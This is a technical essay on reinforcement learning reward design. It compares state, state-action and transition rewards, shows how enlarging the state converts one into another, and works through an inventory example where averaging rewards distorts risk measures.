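The task of keeping a house between 19 and 21 degrees specifies only the house's temperature, so the same R(s) works for a house with radiators and a house with a heat pump, although the controller has to act differently in each.

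A rule that drivers must signal before a turn is usually about what the driver does. If the bulb has failed, a driver who pushed the lever has still done what we asked, but a reward that depended on the lamp would penalize her for the failed bulb.

When a household robot drops a fork, that is an event, so a penalty on the transition from gripper to floor applies once per drop. A penalty of 1 for every step that a fork lies on the floor is a sensible reward for keeping the floor tidy but a poor one for careful handling. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 10 for a fork that the robot leaves there forever and 1 for a fork that it picks up after a single step, and the robot is also penalized for forks that people dropped. The transition penalty stays correct if the robot gets a more slippery gripper, whereas a state-action penalty for carrying forks would have to change, because it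 averages over the chance of a drop.

The fork comes from *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017), which uses it as an example of a task for which it is hard to choose reward values. The paper compares a reward function to a program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy, and the same program should work on every input. In the example, an agent should reach a goal without hitting a bad state. Action a1 always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. Action a2 reaches the goal safely with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever. For any p below 1, a2 is the better choice.

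Let the goal pay 1, let each step in a bad state cost r, and let γ = 0.8. Being stuck then costs r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r, and a2 has the higher value only if

$$r\,(1 - 5p) > 0.8\,p$$

At p = 0.1 this requires r > 0.16. At p = 0.3 no value of r works, because a 30% chance of losing 5r is worse than losing r for certain. Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward function can produce the desired behaviour here, but their calculation shows this only for reward functions that give the same penalty for every step in any bad state.

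Hitting a bad state is an event, so the rule is to use a transition reward. If the agent receives a penalty of r once, on entering a bad state, a2 is better whenever r(1 − p) > 0.8p. A penalty of 1 is enough at p = 0.3, and a penalty of 10 is enough for every p up to 0.92. No fixed penalty works for every p below 1, so the choice of reward still depends partly on the environment. A transition reward would also not be enough if the agent could leave one bad state and enter another, because only the first entry should count. The agent would then need a memory of whether it had already failed, and the task language that Littman and colleagues propose adds such a memory to the state.

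### Should a shared reward ignore actions?

Some researchers who infer rewards from behaviour are stricter and allow only state rewards, R(s). Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) argue in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward shared by several dynamics should take this form because the meaning of an action changes with the dynamics. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) make the same restriction in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, on the grounds that how good an action is depends on the dynamics.

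For tasks about outcomes, this is a good reason to leave out the action, but not the next state. The reward for alternating depends on s and s' but not on the action, and it works in both wirings, although no state-only reward works in either. For tasks about conduct, the argument fails altogether, because R(s,a) can express the task in Theorem 4.7 across both wirings and R(s) can't. Even in the continuous maze that Kleine Buening and colleagues use in their experiments, the agent receives a penalty for its actions as well as a reward of 1 for each target it collects.

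### Tasks about what the agent could do

Some tasks fall outside the rule. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". This instruction is about what the dynamics make possible, not about conduct, events or conditions in the sense above, because the agent doesn't have to return. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and represent them by a reward function that takes the dynamics as an extra argument.

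For any one environment, a designer can fill in the dynamics and turn the modal reward into an ordinary one. By Theorem 3 in the same paper, no ordinary reward orders policies correctly in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous". A modal reward is vacuous if some ordinary reward matches it in every environment, so this half of the theorem is true almost by definition. Its importance depends on whether any natural tasks are not vacuous, and a task with a locked door is one example.

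Suppose the agent starts in room 1 of wiring X, and the designer wants it to move to room 2 and work there, provided that it could get back. In a second version of the environment the door locks behind the agent, so both actions in room 2 leave it there. The agent should then stay in room 1. Compare taking a1 forever with taking a2 once and a1 from then on. Each of these behaviours produces exactly the same states, actions and next states in both versions, so with γ = 0.9 their returns are the same in both:

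$$10\,R(1,a_1,1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(1,a_2,2) + 9\,R(2,a_1,2)$$

The designer needs the second to be larger when the door opens from inside and smaller when it doesn't. No reward function of any signature can satisfy both requirements.

Writing a separate reward for each environment would solve this, but Skalse and Abate consider it a poor solution. For the instruction about returning, the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can reach the start, and much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that nobody has mapped. A program could compute the list if it had a good simulator. Skalse and Abate also want modal tasks for when the simulator is imperfect, because an agent told to avoid states from which it could quickly become unsafe may have more room for error than one told only to avoid unsafe states.

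## Converting one signature into another by enlarging the state

No state-only reward can express the alternating task in the two rooms, because the room alone doesn't show whether the agent has just switched. If the designer can change the environment, they can add states that record the switch, and a reward on states is then enough. There are two standard ways to add these states.

### Inserting a state after each action

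Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, works out the first conversion in Russell and Norvig's *Exercise 17.6*, from R(s,a,s') to R(s,a), by splitting each step into two half-steps:

1. For every transition (s,a,s') that can happen, add an intermediate state pre(s,a,s').
2. Let action a in state s lead to pre(s,a,s') with probability P(s'|s,a), for a reward of 0.
3. Give the intermediate state a single action, which always leads to s' and has a reward of R(s,a,s')/√γ.
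4. Replace the discount factor γ with √γ.

By the time the reward arrives, the outcome of the action is already part of the state. To verify that returns are unchanged, take the reward r_t from step t of the original environment. In the new one it arrives at half-step 2t + 1, so it contributes

$$(\sqrt{\gamma})^{2t+1}\cdot\frac{r_t}{\sqrt{\gamma}} = \gamma^t r_t$$

which is its original contribution. Busa checks the same thing through the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards is worth

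$$\sqrt{\gamma}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[\frac{R(s,a,s')}{\sqrt{\gamma}}+\sqrt{\gamma}\,V(s')\right]=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

and the right-hand side is the Bellman expression for the original environment.

For the recycling robot with γ = 0.9, the discount per half-step is √γ, or about 0.949. Searching on a low battery now leads to one of two intermediate states. With probability 0.8 the charge has held and the reward is 2/0.949 = 2.11. Otherwise the battery has died and the reward is −3/0.949 = −3.16. Discounting by one half-step brings these back to 2 and −3, whereas averaging out the next state would replace both with 1. An older, less reliable battery changes how often the robot reaches each intermediate state but not the reward it receives there.

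Busa leaves the conversion from R(s,a) to R(s) to the reader, calling it "the same principle". One intermediate state, post(s,a), for each state-action pair is enough. Action a in s leads to post(s,a) with certainty, and the only action there leads to s' with probability P(s'|s,a). The reward is R(s,a)/√γ in post(s,a) and 0 in the original states. The reward r_t again arrives at half-step 2t + 1, so the calculation above applies. In the alternating task, the reward of 1 for a2 becomes a reward of 1.054 in post(room 1, a2) and post(room 2, a2). An agent that keeps switching collects discounted rewards of 0.949 × 1.054 = 1, then 0.9, 0.81 and so on, for the same total of 10.

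Busa's construction is enough on its own to convert R(s,a,s') to R(s). Each intermediate state has only one action and the original states all have a reward of 0, so the new reward depends only on the state. Doing both conversions in sequence would split every step into four and change the discount factor from γ to its fourth root, for no benefit.

The new discount factor is essential. If γ stayed at 0.9 per half-step, a full step would discount rewards by 0.81 instead of 0.9, and the agent might give up a distant reward that it should pursue. Likewise, a task with a limit of N steps needs a limit of 2N half-steps.

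### Making the last transition the state

Ma and Yu keep the original time steps and store the memory in the state. They wanted to use risk formulas that accept only state-only rewards, without changing the spread of returns. MIT's *HW 6* (2026) informally describes being in the new state (s,a,s') as being in s' after taking a in s. For a reward R(s,a,s'), the construction is as follows.

- **States:** every transition (s,a,s') that can happen, plus a starting state w_s for each original state s.
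- **Start:** w_s, with the probability that the original environment starts in s.
- **Dynamics:** action a' in (s,a,s') leads to (s',a',s'') with probability P(s''|s',a'). Action a in w_s leads to (s,a,s') with probability P(s'|s,a).
- **Reward:** R(s,a,s')/γ in (s,a,s'), and 0 in every starting state.

The reward r_t now arrives one step late, at time t + 1, and dividing it by γ cancels the extra discounting: γ^(t+1) · r_t/γ = γ^t r_t. If the reward is random, the new state also has to include the amount received.

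Ma and Yu's earlier version had no starting states and put the agent directly into its first transition. That transition depends on the first action, so the start distribution depends on the policy. This works for evaluating one fixed policy, but comparing policies requires the same start distribution for all of them.

The alternating task is a small example. The agent starts in room 1 of wiring X with γ = 0.9, and the original reward is 1 for any change of room. Four transitions are possible, and only one starting state is needed.

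| New state | Room the agent is in | a1 leads to | a2 leads to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | (1, a1, 1) | (1, a2, 2) | 0 |
| (1, a1, 1) | 1 | (1, a1, 1) | (1, a2, 2) | 0 |
| (1, a2, 2) | 2 | (2, a1, 2) | (2, a2, 1) | 1.11 |
| (2, a1, 2) | 2 | (2, a1, 2) | (2, a2, 1) | 0 |
| (2, a2, 1) | 1 | (1, a1, 1) | (1, a2, 2) | 1.11 |

An agent that keeps switching receives 0 at first and then 1.11 at every step, for a return of 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.81 × 1.11 + … = 10. Never switching gives a return of 0, and switching once gives a return of 1. The transition reward gave the same returns in the original rooms, but the reward now depends only on the state.

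Both constructions also work for several environments at once, as long as the designer includes every transition that can happen in any of them. Across wirings X and Y, all eight transitions can happen. If the four that change rooms get the higher reward, the same state-only reward expresses the alternating task in both wirings.

### Counting the states

In the worst case, every action can lead from any state to any state, so there are |S|²|A| transitions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Ma and Yu's construction uses these transitions as states and adds |S| starting states, while Busa's keeps the |S| original states and adds the transitions, so both have |S|²|A| + |S| states in total. The table gives the counts for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions.

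| What the new environment contains | Worst case | Deterministic dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| original states and one pre(s,a,s') per transition | 40,100 | 500 |
| original states and one post(s,a) per state-action pair | 500 | 500 |
| last transitions and starting states | 40,100 | 500 |
| current state and last reward, for rewards of 0 or 1 | 200 | 200 |

Real environments are often close to the case in the right-hand column. If every action can lead to three states, there are 1,200 transitions, and the total is 1,300.

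The two enlarged environments have the same number of states, but planning in them takes different amounts of computation. Value iteration, a standard planning method, repeatedly recomputes the value of each state from the values of its possible successors. One pass over the original environment involves 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 terms in the worst case. With last transitions as states, it involves 40,100 × 4 × 100, or about 16 million. With intermediate states, it involves only 80,000, because each intermediate state has one action and one successor. The method then needs about twice as many passes, however, because the discount is milder.

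The second row is for state-action rewards. A designer who has a transition reward but cares only about expected return in one known environment can average the reward over next states and then use this row.

The last row simplifies Ma and Yu's construction. The reward in state (s,a,s') depends on the old transition only through the amount R(s,a,s'), so the new state only needs to hold s' and that amount. In the alternating example, w₁ and (1, a1, 1) have the same reward and the same successors, so the designer can merge them and use four states instead of five. *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping* (2019) treats the last-transition construction as an MDP homomorphism, a map between MDPs that preserves their dynamics and rewards. Such maps show which states the designer can merge.

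### Which policies and tasks carry over

*HW 6* defines a reduction between two classes of MDPs as converting the MDP, finding an optimal policy for the new one, and converting that policy back. Both constructions allow this, but they treat the other policies differently.

With intermediate states, the agent makes its decisions in the original states, which contain no memory of the past. Policies in the two environments therefore correspond one to one, and corresponding policies have equal values. A state-only reward in the new environment can express exactly the tasks that a transition reward could express in the old one. In wiring X with the coin-toss start, this increases the number of policy sets that R(s) can express from 3 to 9 out of 15.

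With last transitions as states, every original policy has a counterpart that ignores the remembered part and produces the same rewards with the same probabilities. There are also new policies, because the agent can act differently in the same room depending on how it got there. The five states of the alternating example allow 2⁵ = 32 deterministic policies, compared with 4 in the original rooms. One of the new policies spends two steps in each room before moving on, which no policy based only on the current room can do. It switches rooms if the last action was to stay, and stays otherwise.

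These additions can't raise the best achievable return for a converted reward, since the same futures are possible from every copy of a room. A new policy may still tie for best by taking different optimal actions in different copies of the same room. To convert such a policy back, the designer picks, for each room, any copy that the policy reaches and uses the policy's action in that copy.

The designer can also use rewards on the new states that weren't converted from the old ones, and some of these express tasks that no Markov reward on the old states can express. One example is Abel and colleagues' grid-world task, "always move the same direction". Suppose the agent may start in any square and must never turn during a run. If the state is only the square (x, y), any reward that makes all straight paths optimal makes every policy optimal.

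Now let the state also hold the last direction, with "none" at the start, and set the reward to 1 whenever the agent repeats that direction. With γ = 0.9, an agent that never turns gets 0 for its first step and 1 for every later step, for a return of 9. An agent that turns once, on its third step, loses 0.81 and gets 8.19. Each turn forfeits that step's reward, which the agent can't recover later, so the optimal policies are exactly those that never turn. On a grid of 25 squares, this takes 25 × 5 = 125 states.

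The memory lets the reward relate steps within one run, but not steps in separate runs. If the designer wants the agent to go in the same direction from every starting square, the agent may still go left from one square and up from another under this reward. Adding more history doesn't help, because the current run contains no information about what the agent would have done from a different square. The XOR task remains inexpressible for the same reason, since it requires the agent's action after one result of the coin toss to differ from its action after the other.

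### Storing only what the reward needs

Many tasks depend on some of the history before the last step, but few depend on all of it. A reward machine tracks only the relevant part of the history, using a finite automaton, which is a device with a fixed list of internal states. As defined in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), it changes state in response to events such as "the agent picked up the key" and outputs a reward with each change. The designer makes the reward Markov again by adding the machine's current state to the environment's state.

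In the mining example in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent has to find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, then reach a marketplace, where it gets a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. The reward depends on what the agent found earlier, so a machine with five states tracks its progress: nothing found yet, equipment found, gold found, platinum found, and finished. Adding the machine's state to the grid state gives a new environment with at most five times as many states, however long the trip takes. Standard learning algorithms then work on the task because its reward no longer depends on history.

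### When the signature is more than a formality

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, conclude that the choice of signature is "usually a formality" when modelling a task. They rely on Russell and Norvig's construction, which turns an MDP that uses the full R(s,a,s') into an equivalent one with a simpler reward and some auxiliary states. They don't extend this conclusion to modelling data, because a researcher may have no observations of the auxiliary states. Assuming R(s) then amounts to assuming that the person being studied doesn't care about the action or the next state.

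Whether the auxiliary states are missing depends on the data. If a log records every state and action in order, the researcher can work out the last transition at every step. But suppose the log contains only the sequence of rooms, and the door out of room 1 sticks one time in five. Two entries in a row for room 1 may mean that the person chose to stay, or that they tried the door and it stuck. These are different transitions, and the person may feel very differently about them, but the researcher can't tell from the log which one occurred.

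*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) raises two further problems that remain even with a complete log, when people's choices depend on the rewards they have already collected. Adding the sum of past rewards to the state would make their behaviour Markov, but a researcher trying to infer the reward doesn't know that sum, so the state would have to hold the entire sequence of past states and actions. In the two rooms, there are already 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories after ten steps from a single starting room. The researcher can't store only the last reward either, because that is also unknown.

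The other problem is that inference requires an assumption about how people choose, for example that they usually take the better action but sometimes make mistakes. An assumption that is realistic for someone who looks at the current room may not be for someone who supposedly treats every history as a separate situation.

For modelling tasks, the conclusion of Skalse and colleagues holds as long as the designer can rebuild the environment. Often the designer can't, because sensors or someone else's software determine the state. Abel and colleagues mention a related case as future work, in which Alice doesn't know how Bob represents the state. Suppose the agent on the grid receives only its coordinates. The designer's program can still store the last direction and reward the agent for repeating it, but going left from the same square can then earn a reward of 1 on one visit and 0 on the next,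 for no reason the agent can observe. A learner that keeps one estimate for each square and direction will average the two rewards.

In this case the agent can easily fix the problem by storing its own last action. Events in the world are harder to add to the state because the agent may not be able to sense them. For example, a robot that can't sense whether a fork has slipped from its gripper can't use a state called "the fork has just slipped", even if the designer's model contains one.

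More states also mean more to learn. The designer knows that two copies of a room have the same future, but the learner has to discover this. If it keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, an environment with 100 states and 4 actions requires 400 estimates. Using last transitions as states raises this to 2,000 under deterministic dynamics and 160,400 in the worst case, and experience in one copy of a room doesn't improve the estimates for another. A learner that generalises, such as a neural network, can share experience between copies, but it first has to learn that the remembered part of the state doesn't affect what happens next.

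The state space grows much more when the state has to remember more steps. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) studies agents whose actions take effect only after several steps. Adding all the pending actions to the state handles the delay, but the number of states grows exponentially with its length. With 4 actions and a delay of 5 steps, each original state has 4⁵ = 1,024 copies. The paper proves that the agent can achieve the maximum return without these copies by using a deterministic policy that is defined on the original states and changes over time.

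A designer who has an ordinary transition reward and cares only about expected return can also usually avoid enlarging the state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, receives the reward as one number per step and needs no formula for it. It can use R(s,a,s') on the original states, and its estimates average over the next states, so the designer doesn't have to compute the mean reward.

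## When the spread of returns matters

Averaging rewards over the next state preserves expected return, which is all that many designers need. But a shop owner may care more about covering the rent than about average profit, and a hospital may accept slightly worse average results to avoid a rare disaster. These goals depend on the whole distribution of returns. Averaging changes that distribution, so it can change which policy is best.

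### One day in a small shop

Ma and Yu demonstrate this with an inventory problem. A shop has room for two items, and each morning the owner may order more stock. An order costs 4 plus 2 per item, and each sale brings in 8. Customers want 0, 1 or 2 items with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The state is the stock in the morning, the action is the size of the order, and the next state is the stock left over. The reward depends on the next state because the leftover stock shows how many items the shop sold.

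Suppose the store is empty and the owner orders two items, for a cost of 8. Selling both gives a reward of 16 − 8 = 8, selling one gives 0, and selling none gives −8. The mean is 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−8) = 0. A state-action reward equal to this mean does not show the 25% chance of losing 8.

In fact, every possible order from an empty store averages 0.

| Order | Possible rewards | Averaged reward | Chance of a loss |
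|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| one | 2 (75%), −6 (25%) | 0 | 25% |
| two | 8 (25%), 0 (50%), −8 (25%) | 0 | 25% |

If the shop closes for good that evening and leftover stock is worthless, an owner who maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer any of these orders. An owner who can't afford a loss should order nothing, and one who needs to make 5 by the evening should order two, but the averaged reward doesn't support either choice.

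### Value-at-Risk

Value-at-Risk, a measure from finance, makes such goals precise. Ma and Yu use it in two senses. Write Φ for the return.

- Given a probability α, find the highest threshold that some policy exceeds with at least that probability.
- Given a threshold τ, find the highest probability with which some policy exceeds it.

In symbols, where sup means the least upper bound:

$$\rho_\alpha = \sup\{\tau : P(\Phi > \tau) \ge \alpha \text{ for some policy}\}, \qquad \eta_\tau = \sup_{\pi} P(\Phi > \tau)$$

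For the single day with α = 0.9, the threshold is −8 for ordering two items, −6 for ordering one and 0 for ordering none, so ordering none is best. With the threshold fixed at 5, ordering two succeeds with probability 0.25 and the other orders never succeed. With the averaged reward, all three orders tie on both questions.

Other papers measure the level from the bottom of the distribution. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) define Value-at-Risk at level 0.1 as the return at the edge of the worst 10% of outcomes, which corresponds to α = 0.9 here.

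### A second day

In their earlier paper, Ma and Yu let the shop run for two days and value each leftover item at 1. To maximise the expected total, the owner should order two items whenever the shop is empty and none otherwise. With the parameters Ma and Yu list, this gives 5.625 under both the actual and the averaged reward, although they print 6.5625. But the two rewards give different chances of reaching a target.

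| Target for the two-day total | Best chance with actual rewards | Best chance with averaged rewards |
|---|---|---|
| at least 7.5 | 0.6875 | 0.25 |
| at least 9 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |

For the target of 9, the owner should start by ordering two items. What happens next depends on the first day's sales:

- If both items sell, the owner is 8 ahead. Ordering one more item then reaches the target with probability 0.75.
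- If one item sells, the owner has broken even. Reaching 9 requires ordering another item and selling both, which has probability 0.25.
- If nothing sells, the owner is 8 behind and can't reach 9.

The total chance is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.3125.

With the averaged reward, the first day's reward is 0 whatever happens. The owner can then reach 9 only by selling nothing on the first day, because two items in stock have an averaged reward of 8 on the second day and a leftover item adds 1. Reaching 9 this way has probability 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, but the real owner can't reach 9 after selling nothing on the first day. In the other two cases, no order can reach 9 under the averaged reward, so all orders look equally good. An owner who therefore orders nothing on the second day has no chance of reaching 9 with the real reward.

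Ma and Yu calculate these probabilities by including the running total in the state and giving a reward of 1 at the end if the total reaches the target. The probability then equals the expected reward, which ordinary planning methods can maximise. This doesn't correct the error from averaging rewards, because the running total then adds up amounts that the owner never received.

### The longer experiment

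The later paper by Ma and Yu uses an infinite horizon with γ = 0.95 and adds a fee of 1 for each item in stock in the morning. They study the policy of ordering 2, 1 or 0 items when the stock is 0, 1 or 2, which fills the store every day.

Ma and Yu estimate the distribution of returns twice, once with the averaged reward and once with a state that records the last transition. Both estimates use a formula for the variance of returns that only works if the current state determines the reward. They then draw a normal curve with the calculated mean and variance and compare it with simulated returns from 50 repetitions of 1,000 steps.

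Ma and Yu measured error by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. It was about 0.145 for the averaged reward and 0.012 for the enlarged state. So for some target, using the averaged reward gives an error of about 14.5 percentage points in the chance of falling short. They also calculated the highest chance of exceeding each target across all deterministic policies, where averaging caused an error of up to about 0.150.

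We can check the direction of this result exactly because the policy fills the store every day, which makes each day's leftover stock independent of the previous day's. With the listed parameters, the mean return is 38 under both rewards, but the standard deviation is 12.1 with the actual rewards and 7.1 with the averaged ones. Normal curves with these spreads differ by up to 0.12, a little less than the reported 0.145.

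This problem has only three states, and the size of the error will differ in other problems. The normal approximation is also a limitation because, as Ma and Yu note, no central limit theorem covers discounted returns. It fits well here but could fail badly where a rare disaster dominates the risk. The two-day results are exact and don't depend on the approximation.

### Why averaging usually reduces the variance

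Ma and Yu explain the smaller spread by grouping the days by the morning's stock. Within each group, rewards vary with demand, which contributes a variance of 8² × 0.5 = 32. The groups also have different mean rewards (0, 1 and 6 for a stock of 0, 1 and 2), which contributes another 5.5. Averaging removes the variance within groups, so the variance of a single day's reward falls from 37.5 to 5.5.

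This argument covers a single step, but over a whole trajectory averaging can increase the variance of the return. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a rich room, where the agent collects 10, or a poor room, where it collects nothing. To make up for the difference, the designer adds a reward of 10 for the transition into the poor room. Without discounting, every trajectory then returns 10. Averaging the transition reward over the two outcomes gives the agent 5 in either case, so its return becomes 15 or 5. A cautious agent might now avoid the action, even though it carries no risk under the original rewards.

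Adding the right amount of noise to a state-action reward doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent receives 10 or 0 at random, regardless of which room it enters, its return can be 20, 10 or 0. The shop has the same problem, because selling two items is good today but leaves an empty store, so tomorrow's order costs more. Noise that is independent of the next state doesn't preserve this connection between today's sales and tomorrow's cost.

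| Reward in the shop | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| averaged over the next state | 38 | 7.1 |
| actual transition reward | 38 | 12.1 |
| state-action reward with independent noise of the right size | 38 | 19.5 |

### Random rewards and random policies

So far each transition has had a fixed reward. In a real shop the price might vary too, so the same order and sales could bring in different amounts. Theorem 4 of Ma and Yu covers these *stochastic rewards*. If there are finitely many possible amounts, and the state stores the amount received along with the last transition, then a deterministic state-only reward preserves the distribution of returns under every original policy, including randomised ones.

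Averaging the reward over a randomised policy's actions also distorts the distribution of returns. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a single state. If the reward depends on the action and the policy randomises, the return is random, but the averaged reward produces the same return every time.

In a follow-up, *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping*, Ma and Yu combined both complications, stochastic rewards and a randomised policy, in a two-state example. They estimated two other measures of risk. For the first, the mean return minus a multiple of its standard deviation, estimates from the enlarged state were close to the simulated values, but estimates from the averaged reward were not. The second was an exponential utility, which penalises low returns more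 heavily as a parameter moves away from zero. The enlarged state gave accurate estimates of this utility only for weak risk preferences, because the estimates used only the mean and variance.

Under Theorem 4, the original policies keep their returns, but the theorem doesn't establish which policy is best. A risk-averse agent may do better by remembering how much reward it has collected so far, which the last transition doesn't contain. Designers generally can't avoid this problem by writing a different reward, because Skalse and Abate prove that for γ ≥ 0.5 no Markov reward reproduces the standard risk-averse utilities of another reward's return.

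### What recent methods assume

Much recent work on risk uses conditional Value-at-Risk, or CVaR, which is roughly the mean of the worst α share of returns. For ordering two items from an empty store, the CVaR at α = 0.25 is −8, while the averaged reward gives 0. Many methods for maximising CVaR add a running total, or budget, to the state.

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) updates the budget z to (r(s,a) + z)/γ after each step. Its theory assumes a deterministic state-action reward. If the shop owner starts with a budget of 0 and γ = 0.95, ordering two items should change the budget to 8.42, 0 or −8.42, but with the averaged reward it always stays at 0. The planning algorithm takes r(s,a) as an input, so it would make this error if given an average. The Q-learning version updates the budget with the observed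 reward, but its convergence proof still assumes a deterministic reward.

Several other papers start from R(s,a). *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) assumes deterministic state-action rewards for simplicity, and *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines the reward the same way. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) learns a state-action reward from people's judgements and subtracts it from the budget at each step. These assumptions are harmless if the reward really has that form, but they cause problems when a user averages a transition reward to fit it.

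*Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) allows the reward for a state and action to be random. As the shop example shows, this is enough only if the reward keeps its connection to the next state. The influential *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) studies the full distribution of returns but explicitly drops that connection by assuming that the reward, the transition and the return from the next state are independent. *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2012) makes the weaker assumption that the reward and the later return are independent once the next state is known, which allows for transition rewards.

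Other recent work also keeps the connection between the reward and the next state. *ADDQ* (2025) uses their joint probability. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues let the agent observe a possibly random reward together with the next state and add that reward to a running total, which they call "stock". Godbout and Durand use R(s,a,s'). Their CVaR calculation gives extra weight to bad next states, so each next state needs its own reward. For stochastic rewards with discrete distributions, they recommend enlarging the state.

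### Deciding whether to average

Before averaging rewards, a designer should check whether anything later depends on more than the mean return. Examples include a target probability, a limit on bad outcomes, a variance penalty or a report of how often the shop loses money.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) notes that distributional methods, which learn the whole distribution of returns, typically still optimise its mean. An algorithm's name therefore doesn't settle whether the spread of returns matters. If the method optimises the mean, averaging the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged but makes the learned distribution wrong, which matters if someone later uses it to judge risk.

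If only the mean return matters, R(s,a) is enough in a known environment. Otherwise the designer should keep R(s,a,s') and choose a method that processes each reward together with its next state. If the method accepts only R(s) or R(s,a), the designer can enlarge the state.

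## Paying a reward on entering or on leaving a state

After choosing a reward R(s) for each state, a designer still has to decide whether the agent receives it on leaving the state or on entering it. When the agent moves from room 1 to room 2, it receives R(room 1) if rewarded on leaving and R(room 2) if rewarded on entering. Staying in a room counts as leaving it and entering it again. If s_t is the state at step t, the agent receives R(s_t) at step t when rewarded on leaving and R(s_{t+1}) when rewarded on entering.

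In *Making Complex Decisions*, Russell and Norvig count the start state's reward first, so the agent receives each state's reward on leaving it. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the subscript t + 1 on Sutton and Barto's rewards only labels the time and doesn't mean that the reward is for entering a state. In one of their grid examples, any action in a special square earns 10 and takes the agent elsewhere, so the reward depends on the square the agent leaves.

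### When the timing makes no difference

Suppose the agent acts forever, γ is constant and all rewards are on states. The two returns are then

$$G_{\text{leave}} = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \cdots$$

$$G_{\text{enter}} = R(s_1) + \gamma R(s_2) + \cdots = \frac{G_{\text{leave}} - R(s_0)}{\gamma}$$

No policy can influence the start state. Paying the reward on entering a state instead of on leaving it therefore subtracts the start state's expected reward from every policy's value and divides every result by the same number, so the policies keep their order. In wiring X with the coin-toss start and rewards of 1 and −1, the start state's expected reward is 0, and the values change from 9, 0, 0 and −9 to 10, 0, 0 and −10.

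A reward on the next state, R(s'), is formally a transition reward, but in this setting it expresses no more tasks than R(s). It therefore can't express the alternating task either.

Published numbers for Russell and Norvig's grid show the same shift. Every ordinary square has a reward of −0.04, the two exits have rewards of +1 and −1, and there is no discounting. Russell and Norvig give the first three squares of the top row utilities of 0.812, 0.868 and 0.918. The tutorial *MDP* attaches the rewards to the transitions into each square and gets 0.852, 0.908 and 0.958. Each utility is 0.04 higher because the starting square's reward is no longer counted. The best policy is the same. The identity still holds when the episode ends here because both versions count the exit's reward.

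### Costs that stay where they are

The identity holds only if every reward shifts by the same number of steps. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.95 for the action of entering a side room and a reward of 1 for the room itself, and leaves after one step. The −0.95 arrives immediately under either timing because it is attached to the action. With γ = 0.9, the move is worth 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 if the room's reward arrives on entry and 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05 if it arrives a step later. The agent should therefore enter under the first timing and stay out under the second.

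The problem remains even if the agent can stay in the room forever. With γ = 0.9, the room is then worth 10 if the agent gets each reward on entry and 9 if it gets each reward on leaving, so a one-off penalty of 9.5 makes the room worth entering only in the first case. Giving the rewards on leaving delays each one by a step, which multiplies their total by γ however long the stay, while the penalty keeps its full weight. The designer can correct for this by raising the reward on leaving to 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 per step.

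### The last state

If the agent takes only N actions, the leaving timing counts the states s₀ to s_{N−1}, while the entering timing counts s₁ to s_N:

$$G_{\text{leave}} = R(s_0) + \gamma\,G_{\text{enter}} - \gamma^N R(s_N)$$

The final term depends on where the agent ends up, which depends on the policy. The returns below are for two steps from room 1 in wiring X, with rewards of 1 and −1.

| Actions | Rooms | Return on leaving | Return on entering |
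|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 1, 1, 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| stay, switch | 1, 1, 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| switch, switch | 1, 2, 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| switch, stay | 1, 2, 2 | 0.1 | −1.9 |

On leaving, the second action never matters. On entering, it separates all four trajectories.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small problem in which the best plan depends on leaving out the final state's reward. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. In B, its only action gives a reward of −1 and keeps it there. The best plan is to jump on the last step, because the episode ends before the agent receives the −1. If the −1 came on entering B, that jump would earn 1 − 1 = 0 and the agent would have no reason to make it.

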